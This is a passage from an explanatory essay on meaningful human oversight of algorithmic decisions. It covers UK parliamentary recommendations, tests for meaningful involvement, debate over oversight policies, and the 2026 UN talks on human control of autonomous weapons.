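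### Meaningful involvement

The UK kept an amended version of the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, recommends one. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings for the report. It concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement in a decision.

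The committee objects in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that existing UK law puts most of the responsibility on the organisations that use AI rather than those that design it. It wants duties for companies at every stage, advance approval for high-risk systems, and a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions. These are only recommendations, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments. Privacy International gave evidence to the inquiry and is campaigning for such a law.

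*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes three tests for meaningful human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that if any of the three is missing, having a human in the loop can hide that the machine is really deciding.

For the refused loan, controllability depends on whether the officer has the information, time and technical means to stop a wrong refusal. Authority depends on whether the bank allows her to do so in practice. If overrides count against her at her annual review, she lacks that authority even if she has the technical means. Contestability depends on whether the applicant knows that a program was involved, gets reasons that fit her case, and has an effective way to complain.

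These tests are clearly better than asking whether a person was present, and a bank could fail any one while passing the other two. But they don't test whether the person's judgement is good. The mid-Atlantic bail judges were free to override the algorithm, but most did so no better than chance. Crick accepts that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. This evidence has to include how often the overrides were right.

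### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green argued that they can in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises the policies as three types: some restrict fully automated decisions, others emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and the rest require meaningful human input.

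Green starts from the experiments showing that reviewers often miss an algorithm's errors. If officials can't catch these errors, a policy that relies on them to do so gives the public little protection. It can still reassure people, because an agency accused of using a biased or inaccurate program can reply that an official always makes the final decision. A program the public might otherwise have rejected then stays in use, and the official takes the blame for its mistakes, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

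Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can carry out the oversight it proposes. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. An agency that couldn't produce the evidence would have to change the arrangement or do without the algorithm.

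The EU's data protection supervisor shares some of Green's doubts. Its report, EDPS (2025), finds that many common assumptions about human overseers are too optimistic, including that operators have the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, and that explanations improve oversight.

Several scholars accept that oversight often fails but draw a different conclusion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers can be effective if they have enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A tired loan officer clearing 200 files a day lacks at least one of these, but her bank could fix that by giving her fewer files. Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes planning for overseers' failures, as democracies plan for bad rulers.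 Its safeguards include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together.

In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Isabella Banks argues that professionals learn to judge a program's output by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Output that seems certain may discourage them from asking a colleague, and then they lose some of the expertise they need to oversee the program. This argument fits the Colorado child protection trial, in which teams discussed the score together, though the trial didn't compare teams with people working alone.

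Rebecca Crootof and colleagues argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. The person may also be there to justify the decision, answer for it, or slow the process down. A judge who never improves on an algorithm's predictions can still listen to the defendant and give reasons in open court. Green's evidence doesn't count against these purposes, but an agency that relies on them should stop claiming that the judge makes the system more accurate.

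Green's premise is too strong if it means that reviewers always fail, since Allegheny's call workers caught many of their program's errors. The remedy would still work, because an agency with reviewers like these could prove that they catch errors. A bigger problem is that trials take years, and agencies have rarely had to prove that their officials decide well without a program. If only the new arrangement has to pass the test, the public may be left with an older one that makes more mistakes, so a fair comparison would test both. The remedy also suits private banks poorly. Nobody votes on their lending rules, so a regulator would have to review the evidence instead.

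### Human control over weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For these systems, campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". The phrase has been common in the debate since about 2013 but has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a definition with two conditions.

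*Tracking* requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the reasons that should guide its designers and users, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. A missile battery that fires at anything fast enough fails this condition because it doesn't distinguish a bomber from an airliner. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their moral responsibility for its effects.

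On this account, a soldier can approve every target without being in control. If officials have described the Minab strike correctly, the targeting process failed the tracking condition regardless of who approved the target, because it didn't respond to the fact that the building was a school. An automatic defence against incoming missiles could be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves each shot, if it reliably distinguishes its targets and a commander understands what it will do.

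This account explains why a button isn't enough, but armies would find it hard to apply. It gives no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, and commanders, lawyers and civilians may disagree about which reasons those are. It also wouldn't satisfy people who object on grounds of dignity, such as Pope Leo, because a weapon could meet both conditions without a person choosing each killing.

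The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control". The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, because a commander can exercise judgment when deciding where and when to deploy a weapon. This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to act. But because the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, outsiders can't easily tell when the military has broken its own rule.

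More than ten years of international talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rule. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico led a push to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to this, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers such weapons.

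*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters gave way in stages on the last night. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

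A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts could still agree on useful definitions, but any member can block the result.

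Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, so a similar treaty banning autonomous weapons might leave out two of the countries most able to build them.
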